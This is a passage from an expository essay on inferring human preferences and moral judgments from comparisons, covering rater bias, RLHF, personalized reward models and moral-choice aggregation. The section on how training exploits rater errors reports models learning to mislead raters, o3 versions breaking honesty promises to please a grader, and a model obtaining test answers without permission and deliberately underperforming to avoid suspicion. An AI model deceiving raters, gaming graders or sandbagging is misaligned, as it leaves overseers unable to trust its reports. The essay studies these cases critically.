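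The second explanation is absurd, but preferring simple explanations would do little to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. On this measure, the kind friend and the inept cruel one are about equally simple, because the second description only reverses the goal and the planner of the first. Other absurd explanations are about as simple as any, such as that the person has no goals and just behaves this way, or that their only goal is to do exactly what they do.

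Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a sensible explanation would be longer than the absurd ones because it would have to include many details of human irrationality. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that learning someone's goals requires "normative assumptions", which observation alone cannot supply. People can understand each other because they already share many of these assumptions. The result therefore rules out learning values from behaviour alone, but not from behaviour combined with such assumptions.

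*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early, and still misses the deadline. A system that assumed only random errors could not tell whether the student had wanted to finish earlier or even later. Shah and colleagues tried two additional assumptions separately. The first was that people are close to achieving their goals. The second was that the goals are known for some tasks, so that a system can learn people's biases on those tasks and apply what it learned to others.

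They tested both ideas on simulated agents moving around a grid. Learning the biases gave better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network that learned them planned poorly, which reduced accuracy by more than learning the biases raised it. The second assumption would also be harder to satisfy in ethics, where it would require cases in which we already know what is right.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) found that under certain conditions, a slightly wrong model of human error leads to only slightly wrong conclusions about people's goals. A known bias can even make goals easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards they prefer, so their route does not reveal their preference. An optimist risks the hole and heads straight for the preferred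 reward, so an observer can tell which one they want more.

Some newer methods, such as the one in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), estimate preferences and errors together, starting from assumptions about how likely each is. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying the assumed reliability of raters with the context. These methods can improve on treating all errors as random, but their results still depend on what the developer assumes about people.

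Experiments can sometimes replace an assumption. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a person who repeatedly tries several options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the person's choices. Suppose an option succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but the person overlooks a quarter of the successes. They will think it succeeds 60 per cent of the time and behave just like an unbiased person for whom it does, so the observer can never tell the two apart by watching.

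Confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe, is easier to detect by experiment. If the observer makes a trusted option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person will give it up, but someone with a strong enough confirmation bias will keep choosing it. This test does not detect people who only overlook successes, because they notice failures as well as anyone else.

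An experimenter could use this approach to test a rater's factual beliefs, such as whether a certain kind of lie usually does harm. It would not work on Dev, because he does not expect anything to happen that would prove him wrong about old people.

### Why taste is more forgiving

Someone who chooses wine partly for its attractive label is biased if the question is which wine tastes best. But they may also enjoy a bottle more because of its label. A shop that wants to please this customer needs to know u + b and has no reason to estimate u and b separately.

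Some biases matter even for taste. A customer who tends to pick the bottle on the left will not enjoy the wine more because of where it stood, and a showy wine may become tiresome by the second glass. But the shop can swap the bottles around or ask the customer again after dinner. The customer's later enjoyment is further evidence about what the shop wants to learn.

For the two lies, u + b predicts which one raters will condemn, including the effect of the tears. A developer can use it to forecast their next answer, but not to learn which lie is worse. A developer who wants to fit Carla's personal values could tell her how much the tears affected her choice and ask whether she thinks they should have. If she says they shouldn't have, the effect was a bias by her own standards. Asking Dev about his values would show whether he still holds them, but not whether he is right.

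### How training exploits rater errors

A small bias in the scores can have a large effect once a developer trains a language model to maximize them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a 2026 paper on how raters' condition affects their judgments, considers a bias that shifts an even split between two responses to 53 per cent in favour of one. In the Bradley–Terry model, this adds only 0.12 to the gap between their scores.

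*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a formula in which training multiplies the probability of each response by an amount that grows exponentially with its score. The growth is faster when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weaker. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief half the time, and agreeing scores 0.12 higher than correcting it. With a penalty weight of 1, the trained model agrees 53 per cent of the time, as the raters do. With a weight of 0.1 it agrees 77 per cent of the time, and with a weight of 0.04, 95 per cent.

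This process increases any behaviour that goes with high enough scores, whether or not raters were right to approve of it. Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. In their experiments, responses that agreed often scored higher than responses that corrected the user, and these gaps in score predicted how the model's behaviour changed. The effect nearly disappears when the starting model almost always corrects the user, because there are then hardly any sycophantic responses for training to favour. They also derive a penalty for agreement that prevents sycophancy from increasing. But measuring sycophancy requires knowing which beliefs are false, which is easier to establish in arithmetic than in morality.

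An early experiment showed that training can also make errors harder for people to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each and access to the passage. Ten programming students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run the code.

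After the models were trained, people approved of the question-answering model's answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often and of the programming model's programs 14 points more often, but the share that was correct barely changed. People also became worse at recognising mistakes. When the reward model had learned from judgments of similar answers, readers accepted 65 per cent of wrong answers, up from 41 per cent before training. People accepted wrong programs 18 points more often. The question-answering model had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers, and the programming model had learned to write code that passed simple tests and was harder to read.

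Wen and colleagues used small models that are now far out of date, and the programming model learned from two simple automated tests in place of human ratings, so we can't use the results to estimate how often current models mislead people. But the researchers could detect the problem only because every question had a known answer, and the question of which letter to send the widow has none. A developer with only the approval ratings would have thought both models had improved.

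More recent research suggests that models can learn to aim at whatever their grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents indicating that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and another copy on documents indicating the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

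A version from late in training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training went on.

This is strong evidence that these models' beliefs about the grader affected their behavior. However, the graders were automated, and the versions without safety training may behave differently from released models. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case Anthropic documented in its Claude Mythos model. The model had obtained the correct answers to a test without permission, and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

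Suppose one model behaves honestly only when it predicts that raters will reward honesty, and another is honest regardless. Raters who reward honesty will give both models the same high scores. Better raters would make fewer errors that a model could exploit, but their ratings alone would not distinguish the two models.

### Whose judgment the remedies trust

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses several ways to avoid treating raters' first answers as final. Developers could inform raters better, ask them to reflect, write down principles, or set standards for each role an AI system plays.

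Better information is the natural remedy for raters like Ben. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a hypothetical case in which discussion raises each person's chance of being right from 40 to 80 per cent. With 101 independent raters, the majority would go from being nearly always wrong to nearly always right. Real discussions make people less independent and can spread misleading evidence, but they usually give each person more information.

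Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people most affected by a harm, partly because they tend to know more about it. Both approaches depend on whoever selects the facts and the raters. A rater who knows about the old man's savings but not that the liar was stealing to feed a child may reach a different verdict from one who knows both facts. Dev, however, had all the facts from the beginning. Deciding who has suffered a relevant harm can also require a moral judgment.

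Having raters reflect before choosing changes the target from what they say now to what they would say after thinking it over. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine AI systems that infer what people would want if they thought harder about their values. This is a good target for personal values, because the rater's considered answer is the one with authority. The developer then trusts the rater's judgment after reflection, or a model's prediction of that judgment.

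Even then, somebody has to decide what counts as good reflection. In philosophy, reflective equilibrium is the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. Armstrong and Mindermann object that the idea is underdefined and disputed. They cite evidence that the order of questions can change what people say about their own values, so two equally careful periods of reflection might end differently. As in the kidney studies, a later answer may also come from fatigue rather than better thinking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people sometimes adapt their preferences to oppression or addiction, and that the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones.

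A person can also reflect carefully and still not learn what is right. Dev might think for a month, make all his opinions consistent, and still see nothing wrong with cheating old people. To reject his conclusion, a developer must rely on a standard other than Dev's reflection.

In constitutional AI, a language model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles, and developers then train it on the revisions. People outside the company that develops the model can read such a list and object to particular sentences, which they cannot easily do with thousands of comparisons. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) discusses the advantage of "thick" concepts such as honesty and cruelty over "thin" ones such as good and bad. Calling an act cruel, for example, gives part of the reason for condemning it.

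This approach depends on the judgment of the people who write the principles and of whoever interprets them. Principles can conflict, as when honesty favours the letter that does not mention the husband's pain but kindness may favour the one with the comforting lie. Someone must then decide which principle takes priority. If a language model does this, it may rely on patterns it learned from human judgments, including their errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that formal theories of moral reasoning could help check such decisions, but concede that people would have to judge the theories too.

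Raters who compare two AI responses are usually judging whether a response meets a standard such as helpfulness, harmlessness or truthfulness, rather than saying which one they would want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose treating the comparisons as evidence about the standard. They argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

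Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant admits when it is unsure what a user wants, respects the values behind a request, and does not pretend to know the best option when a choice is hard. It may also refuse to harm others. They do not object to learning a simple score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to weigh quality against cost.

The people affected by a system would negotiate its standards, ideally on grounds that none of them could reasonably reject. This differs from pooling preferences. For example, most users might enjoy a model that copies copyrighted stories, but the agreed standard could let copyright holders refuse permission. If people cannot agree, developers could follow the standards people would agree to under fair conditions. Or each group could use its own system, if this did little harm to anyone else.

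Agreed standards would make more errors correctable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Condorcet's theorem does not require moral realism. A social standard settled before the vote can supply the correct answer. Suppose a society has agreed that medical assistants must not hide a diagnosis from a patient. Raters can then be right or wrong about whether a response breaks that rule, and a developer can inform them, check their answers and combine their votes. The rule would need revision as people's views change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly notes that comparisons record only what people thought when developers collected them.

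But this proposal requires trust in the negotiators and in whoever decides who may take part and which objections are reasonable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that many existing social norms are oppressive. Li warns that communities need institutions to work out and express their values, so groups without such institutions could have less influence. If the agreement is hypothetical, someone must also judge what people would have accepted.

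Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that they offer a fair way to live with moral disagreement and do not claim to have found a universal measure of what is better or worse. This is a good reason to use negotiated standards when people have to share an AI system, but it does not make the standards right. If many people shared Dev's opinion and old people had no part in the negotiations, the society could agree on a rule that allowed assistants to help cheat old people, and raters could apply that rule without making any mistakes.

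## Learning an individual's taste from comparisons

A user's considered answers settle which recipe layout that user likes, but a developer may have only a dozen from any one user, while an ordinary reward model learns from thousands of comparisons or more. Personalization methods differ mainly in how they use other people's choices to make up for this shortage.

### A separate model for each person

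The most direct method is to train a copy of the reward model on only one person's comparisons. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) tried this with 20 professional designers. AI models had generated 400 app screens, four for each of 100 written descriptions, which gives six pairs per description. Each designer judged all 600 pairs, saying whether one screen was better or much better than the other, for a total of 12,000 comparisons.

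The designers often disagreed. Any two of them picked the same screen 62 per cent of the time on average, and Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25. They agreed more about forms (72 per cent) than about login screens or media players (54 to 57 per cent). Thirteen of them later explained their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. Some wanted calm screens with few options, while others found such screens underpowered. Some trusted light colours, and others thought dark ones looked more expensive.

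Peng and colleagues started with an existing model that scores screens. For each designer, they adjusted the model's last layer using 360 of that designer's comparisons, then tested it on 120 comparisons of screens that were new to the model. The personal models predicted 60.2 per cent of choices on average. One model trained on all the designers' comparisons, 20 times as many, predicted 57.5 per cent, and the original model predicted 55.1 per cent.

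So a little of a person's own data predicted their choices better than a lot of data from the whole group. But the advantage was only about 65 of the 2,400 test choices, and all the designers judged the same 120 test pairs, so some of it may be due to chance. The pooled model was better at predicting the exact answer, including whether a screen was "much better" (41.2 per cent against 34.4). This is surprising, because one designer gave such strong answers 94 per cent of the time and another hardly ever did, a habit that should have been easy for a personal model to learn.

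The pooled model was also less accurate than a single shared score could be. If 75 per cent of designers had favoured the same screen in every pair, two designers would have agreed 62.5 per cent of the time, which is about the observed rate. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would then be right about 75 per cent of choices without using any information about individuals. Other patterns of disagreement with the same rate of agreement would lower this figure, but not below 62 per cent. Some of the pooled model's errors therefore came from scoring screens badly rather than from ignoring personal taste.

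### A few weights per person

A model trained on one designer has to learn what makes a screen crowded as well as whether this designer minds. Everybody's comparisons can help with the first, which leaves much less to learn from the designer. This is the idea behind reward factorization, which gives user u's score for an option x as

r_u(x) = w_u · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is a short list of scores for option x, the same for every user, and w_u is the list of weights that user u puts on those scores. The dot means multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two options' weighted totals into the probability that the user chooses one over the other.

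Suppose there are two shared scores, one for brevity and one for pictures. Recipe layout A scores 2 for brevity and 0 for pictures, and layout B scores 1 for brevity and 2 for pictures.

| User | Weight on brevity | Weight on pictures | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 1.5 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 73% |
| Omar | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 27% |
| Average of the two | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50% |

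Nina will probably choose A and Omar will probably choose B, although both like brevity and pictures. The layouts tie under the average weights, so a pooled model would predict no preference between them. Each user's weights also apply to layouts that neither user has seen. If layout C scores 3 for brevity, layout D scores 1, and they have the same number of pictures, Nina has a 95 per cent chance of choosing C and Omar has a 73 per cent chance.

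Once a developer has the shared scores, they can find a new user's weights by ordinary logistic regression, with one unknown per score. Developers penalize large weights because otherwise the best-fitting weight on brevity would be infinite for a user who always picked the shorter layout. The penalty matters most when there are few comparisons.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, also learn the shared scores from data. They make a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, and enter which response the user chose. A standard technique from linear algebra finds weights and scores whose products roughly reproduce the table, and further training improves the fit. The solution is not unique, because doubling every score and halving every weight leaves all predictions unchanged. So does replacing brevity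 and pictures with two different mixtures of them, with the weights adjusted to match. A developer can therefore use the weights to predict a person's choices, but can't tell from them what the person cares about.

The method also picks the most informative questions. If two options differ by d in their shared scores, its measure of uncertainty about the user's choice is proportional to

√(dᵀH⁻¹d)

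where H records how much the earlier questions have revealed about each weight. H starts at the size of the penalty, and each question adds p(1 − p)ddᵀ, where p is the predicted chance of one answer. Suppose Nina has answered four questions about layouts that differed by 2 in brevity and not at all in pictures, and that the current weights make every answer a toss-up. With a penalty of 1, H is 5 for brevity (1 + 4 × 0.25 × 2²) and still 1 for pictures. Another pair that differs by 2 in brevity has an uncertainty of about 0.9, while a pair that differs by 2 in pictures has an uncertainty of 2. The system should ask about pictures next. In tests with simulated users, 15 questions chosen in this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

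Shenfeld and colleagues then recruited 28 volunteers, who each chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The researchers used the first 15 choices to estimate the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to those weights. Volunteers preferred the adapted version 67 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 57 to 77. But they did not compare it with answers adapted to a different volunteer, so some of the improvement may have been the kind anyone would like.

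*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each person as a mixture of a few typical users, or prototypes. In one version of the method, each prototype has an ideal point, and people like an option more the closer it is to their own ideal. Suppose answers differ only in length, and one prototype's ideal is 50 words while another's is 350. Someone who is two-thirds the first and one-third the second has an ideal of 150 words. A single weight on length could not express a preference for a middle length, since it would always make either the shortest or the longest answer best.

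However, no mixture of these two prototypes has an ideal of 20 words. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not work for new users who fall outside the range of its prototypes. For a simplified version of the method, they prove that the number of comparisons each person must supply grows with the number of prototypes, not with the much greater length of the list of numbers that represents a response inside the model. This result requires enough other users to have contributed comparisons.

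The method does very well when tastes differ sharply. Chen and colleagues tinted images and created one group of users who preferred red tones and another who preferred blue. Their model predicted 95.2 per cent of choices, compared with 75.4 per cent for a model with a single score. They also tested the method on real choices from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset from a website where people entered prompts and chose between AI-generated images. A single prototype was enough to beat earlier models on this dataset. The researchers suspect that such datasets reflect little individual taste, because raters often follow strict criteria and a few people supply much of the data.

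In *Personalize at Test Time* (October 2026), Bai, Hu and colleagues found more individual taste in Pick-a-Pic. They had an AI model label 50,000 images for about 500 attributes, such as art style, colour palette and mood, and used a neural network to compress these labels into 50 shared scores. Each user's weights on the scores were the sum of a common part and a personal part. The personal part was penalised, so a user's weights can move far from the average only if the user has made many comparisons.

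Bai and colleagues set aside 50 comparisons from each of 631 users and fitted the weights to the rest. Personal weights predicted about 77 per cent of those 50 choices, compared with 69.5 per cent when everyone had the same weights. Even for users with only 11 to 20 training comparisons, personal weights improved accuracy by at least 5 percentage points.

This gain is much larger than the designers' models showed, which suggests that the dataset does contain individual taste. The gain may not carry over to ordinary users, because the 631 users were those with the most comparisons. Peng and colleagues made sure that no screen appeared in both training and test comparisons, but Bai and colleagues do not describe doing this. If users judged the same image several times, part of the gain could come from learning about that image.

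In a separate test, Bai and colleagues used invented users whose true weights were known. The fitted weights predicted about 90 per cent of choices but were often wrong. For one user, the true weights were 0.11 on a general aesthetic score and 0.22 on a score called PickScore, but the fitted weights averaged 0 and 0.44. Such scores tend to rise and fall together, so quite different weights can lead to nearly the same choices. This does no harm if the aim is to choose pictures for the user, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know why the user likes them.

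### An inferred user variable

The weighted formula assumes that people differ only in how much each score matters to them. A more flexible method uses a network to turn a user's past choices into a list of numbers, z, and gives z to the reward model along with the prompt and the response. The reward model can then use z in any way that improves its predictions. A new user requires no additional fitting, because the network computes z directly from their choices.

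Shenfeld and colleagues compared their method, which uses weights, with one of this type called variational preference learning. After five answers from a new user, the two were about equal, with AI judges preferring the personalized responses 77 and 78 per cent of the time. After 20 answers, the figure was 85 per cent for the method with weights and 80 per cent for variational preference learning. However, the test favoured weights because the users were language models playing people with two traits each, such as a liking for short answers, and adding up weighted scores suits such simple tastes.

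In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) tested an inferred variable on real people. About 200 users gave some 70,000 ratings to about 5,000 AI-generated images, or about 15 ratings per image. The model trained on these ratings, PAMELA, learned a variable for each user in its training data. It predicts a rating from this variable, the image, the prompt, and details such as the user's age and gender.

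A new user has no variable yet, so the system builds one from 15 images that the user has rated. It represents each image as a list of numbers and averages the lists, giving higher-rated images more weight. It then finds the five training users with the most similar averages and blends their variables, giving the closest users the most weight, so its predictions for the new user are based on what those five users like.

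For 27 new users, PAMELA correctly predicted which of two images a user had rated higher 66.3 per cent of the time. HPSv3, a reward model of general preferences, was correct 64.3 per cent of the time. The two models were almost equally good at predicting average ratings (68.0 and 67.7 per cent), so PAMELA's small advantage probably comes from personalization. Many of the pairs had nearly tied ratings, and when Maerten and colleagues left these out, PAMELA's accuracy rose to nearly 80 per cent.

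The wording of the task also affects what a model learns. Users rated each image's "aesthetic quality" on a slider from bad to excellent, but Maerten and colleagues treat the ratings as a measure of liking. Some users may have rated how well made an image was, whether or not they enjoyed it. A model fitted to those ratings learns a person's opinion about quality, which Hume and Kant thought could be mistaken, and may wrongly predict which images the person would hang on a wall.

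### Explaining past choices

A model can also reason in words about a user's earlier choices. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) uses two models for this. The first writes an explanation, for each past pair, of why the user may have preferred one image. The second uses these explanations to draw up criteria for comparing a new pair, such as realism or imaginative detail. It then scores both images on every criterion and picks the one with the higher total.

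Lee and colleagues had the first model write a correct explanation of each choice and an explanation for the opposite choice, then trained it to favour the correct one. They trained the second on about 4,000 worked examples written by GPT-4o, after removing those that reached the wrong answer.

The system predicted 84.9 per cent of choices on Lee and colleagues' own benchmark, where people had ranked sets of four images made from the same short prompt, but only 63.8 per cent on Pick-a-Pic. The benchmark was an easier test of personalization because the researchers had removed sets of images that people seemed unlikely to disagree about. It was also small, with 75 user records, and the percentages are consistent with a test of only 53 comparisons, of which the system would have got 45 right. When the researchers trained only the first model, accuracy was 70.8 per cent with step-by-step reasoning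 and 39.6 per cent without it, which is no better than guessing.

The written criteria are easier for a user to inspect and correct than a list of 50 weights. But an explanation can predict a user's choices without giving the real reason for them. People have given fluent reasons for choosing faces they had rejected, so a user's approval of the model's explanation would not be strong evidence that it is correct.

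### Separating taste from quality

A model can predict many of a person's choices without having learned anything about their taste. Nearly everyone prefers a portrait with the right number of fingers and a story without grammatical mistakes. A reward model that detects such faults will predict ordinary comparisons well and may appear to measure style.

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove these clues in *Beyond Correctness*. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, including stories, poems, speeches and advertisements. Twenty language models wrote the texts. Automatic checks removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual errors or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators then gave each remaining text a mark from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators favoured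 the same text, the marks differed by at least one point, and the texts' lengths were not too far apart.

Reward models of the usual type, which output a score directly, chose the better text 52.7 per cent of the time on average. According to Ying and colleagues, reward models reach 95 per cent on the objective tasks of an older benchmark, which test things like factual accuracy and safety. (Two of the four models have almost identical English results, which may be a copying error, but leaving one out would raise the average by less than a point.)

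Three reward models that reasoned before choosing did better. The best reached 81.8 per cent in English and 73.3 per cent in Chinese, but the three averaged about 65 per cent, and the weakest score was 50.3 per cent. Reasoning alone does not explain their success, because among fourteen general language models, which averaged 53.9 per cent as judges, those built to reason did no better than the others. Training a model specifically to reason about which response is better may have helped.

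Ying and colleagues also report that scores vary widely between genres. One model, for example, scored 18.2 per cent on Chinese poetry, but this was probably two correct answers out of 11, since nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh. The researchers also did not equalize length completely, since the lengths of the better English texts varied about three times as much as those of the worse ones.

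The benchmark does not compare the same texts with and without errors, so we cannot tell how much of the drop from 95 per cent came from removing the errors. It does show that a reward model can score highly on a general test and still be almost useless for judging style. It provides little evidence about individual taste, because annotators decided the right answers by applying shared criteria.

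Pairs on which two people disagree give a cleaner test of personalization. If Nina prefers image A and Omar prefers image B, a model that gives each image a single score will predict one preference correctly and the other incorrectly. A model without information about the user therefore averages 50 per cent on such pairs, however well it recognises quality. On these pairs, PAMELA was right 61.4 per cent of the time for users in its training data and 55.2 per cent for new users. So it had learned something about individual taste, but it could infer very little about a new user's taste from 15 ratings.

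### From predicting choices to pleasing people

All these studies check whether a model can predict choices it did not see in training. This is close to the right test for taste, because users are the authority on what they like. A model that predicts their considered choices captures most of what the developer wanted to know, even if it misrepresents their reasons.

No model can predict a person's choices perfectly if the person answers inconsistently. The ChatGPT users who compared the same pairs of replies twice favoured the same reply both times in 68 per cent of cases. If a person's answers are that variable, and each is independent of the last, no model can predict more than 80 per cent of them (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). None of the studies of personalization asked its users the same questions again, so it is unclear how much of the models' error is due to users' inconsistency.

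A model can also gain accuracy by learning habits unrelated to taste, such as clicking on the left. The test choices mostly came from the same set of answers as the training choices, so the studies do not show whether a model would still suit the user a year later. Predicting which of two existing pictures a user will choose is easier than making a new one the user will like, because a search for high-scoring pictures can find ones that the model scores too highly.

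It is therefore better to make something for a person and ask whether they like it. Bai and colleagues used their personal scores to guide an image generator, and the resulting images beat ordinary ones in 63 per cent of comparisons. But GPT-5.5 judged those comparisons, using a summary of each user's taste. The users never saw the images, though only they could say with authority whether they liked them.

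Maerten and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite 18 prompts, keeping the versions whose images PAMELA scored highest for one of six users. Participants then compared pairs of images without knowing how the researchers had made them. The 7,650 comparisons included images optimized for the participant, images optimized for someone else, and images from the original prompts.

The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model and reported its scores on the scale used for chess ratings. Images optimized for the participant scored 1065, those optimized for another user 1038, and the originals 1016. On the usual chess scale, a person would choose the image optimized for them over the original about 57 per cent of the time, and over one optimized for another user about 54 per cent of the time. Nearly half of the improvement over the originals was therefore general. The rest was personal,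 which the researchers could measure because they included images optimized for other users.

Images optimized with HPSv3 scored only 959, which means people would choose the original over them about 58 per cent of the time. HPSv3 had predicted users' ratings almost as well as PAMELA, but searching for images with the highest HPSv3 scores produced oversaturated pictures.

### Users who want an ugly picture

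A universal aesthetic score has another problem, which better measurement of average taste would not solve. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, point out that people sometimes want pictures that most people would find ugly or unsettling. An artist might want clashing colours for a satire, or a bleak scene to express grief. They accept that a population has an average taste in a statistical sense, but they object to using it to override what a particular user asks for.

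To test how often this happens, they took 300 ordinary image descriptions and used a language model to rewrite them to include qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting, blur or negative emotion. They generated images from both versions and scored them with reward models. One rewritten prompt described a dim street with a barely visible red bus, meant to evoke loneliness and anxiety. Using this prompt for both images, HPSv3 gave 11.89 to one that fitted it and 14.56 to a conventional image of the scene.

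Guo and colleagues found that image generators trained towards general aesthetic preferences often produced conventionally attractive pictures despite such instructions. They also used HPSv3 to score some famous works of art. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while attractive AI-generated images typically score between 10 and 15.

The bus example is better evidence than the painting. HPSv3 learned to compare generated images, so its low score for a photograph of an expressionist painting may show only that the painting is unlike anything in its training data. In the bus example, the user described how the picture should look, and the reward model gave a higher score to a picture that didn't match the description. That is a mistake by any standard that gives weight to instructions, whether or not gloomy pictures are beautiful.

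Hume's standard of taste relies on practised judges, but reward models mostly learn from whoever supplied the comparisons, so his standard offers little support for a universal score. Even the judgments of a perfect panel of critics would not show which picture suits a user who wants an ugly one for a poster.

Guo and colleagues also worry that developers may exclude disturbing images to protect their reputation and describe this as serving users. They add that if reward models consistently favour cheerful pictures, generators will show less fear, sadness and anger than people feel. These concerns are reasonable, but the experiment with prompts tests only whether models follow instructions, not developers' motives or the effect on viewers.

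They accept that a system may follow general preferences when the user has not asked for anything else. In that case, a shared score is a sensible first guess, which the user's own choices can correct. But a personal score can override a request just as a universal one can. Suppose Nina has always chosen bright, tidy pictures and now asks for a bleak street. A system that maximizes the score it learned from her past choices would brighten the street despite her request.

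## Learning moral judgments from comparisons

If Nina gets a bright picture when she wanted a bleak one, she can say so and ask for another. But moral judgments usually affect someone other than the rater. A patient who is passed over for a donor kidney may never have been one of the raters, and the raters' approval of the result would not show that it was right.

Researchers have nevertheless used much the same methods to turn moral choices into decision rules as they use for pictures and app screens. They describe each option by its features, fit weights to people's choices, and pick the option with the highest score. Two early systems, built on answers collected around 2017, established this approach.

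### A vote on whom a car should spare

The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a driverless car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the visitor chooses the outcome they prefer. Each session has 13 dilemmas. The characters come in 20 types, including a pregnant woman, a male executive, a female doctor and a dog, and some pedestrians are crossing illegally.

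In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 of these choices, made by 1,303,778 people, to build a system that can decide new dilemmas. They described each outcome by 23 numbers, mostly counts of the different characters. Then they used Thurstone's bell-curve version of the model to fit a separate set of 23 weights to each person's choices, and averaged the 1.3 million sets. In a new dilemma, the system scores every outcome with the average weights and chooses the one with the highest score.

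The averaged model adds random variation to each score, so it produces many different rankings of the outcomes. They call the method a vote because they treat these rankings as the ballots of an imaginary electorate and prove that every common voting rule would put the highest-scoring outcome among the winners. A car could therefore choose that outcome in a split second without consulting 1.3 million separate models.

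To test the averaging, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model's decisions with the results of a vote among the separate models. The two agreed 98.2 per cent of the time when a dilemma had two outcomes, and 95.1 per cent when it had ten. Both sides of this comparison are fitted models, and nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen in the test dilemmas. The result therefore shows that averaging loses little information, but not that the separate models describe people well.

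They may not, because the average person made about 14 choices, fewer than the number of weights, so many different sets of weights will usually fit one person's choices perfectly. In a simulation with 20 voters and 20 features, models fitted to 30 choices per voter picked the right winner out of five options 74.6 per cent of the time, compared with 88.2 per cent for models fitted to 100 choices per voter.

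Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this noise to cancel out across voters. They also point to a related project on distributing donated food, in which many participants answered up to 100 questions and the models predicted roughly 90 per cent of their choices. However, averaging would not remove any bias that most voters share.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Some kidney patients have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. A kidney exchange matches these patients so that they can swap donors. Sometimes several plans would produce the same number of transplants. For example, one patient with blood type A may have a donor with type B, while two patients with type B both have donors with type A. Only one of the two can swap donors with the first, and the usual algorithm picks one arbitrarily.

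Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used moral judgments to break such ties. They first asked 100 people which attributes of patients a policy morally should and should not consider. The most popular were age, behaviour that affects health, and general health, though the instructions gave age as an example, which probably raised its count. The researchers reduced each attribute to two values, so that a patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission.

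This makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Another 289 people judged every pair. They chose the 30-year-old light drinker without cancer in 94.0 per cent of that patient's comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in 6.4 per cent.

Freedman and colleagues then fitted a Bradley–Terry model and turned its scores into weights of 1 for the most popular patient, 0.24 for the next and 0.003 for the last. They point out that the weights don't mean saving the first patient is four times as important as saving the second.

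They therefore used the weights cautiously. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of transplants possible that day, and only then uses the weights to choose among the plans that reach this number. It never accepts fewer transplants in order to favor patients with higher weights.

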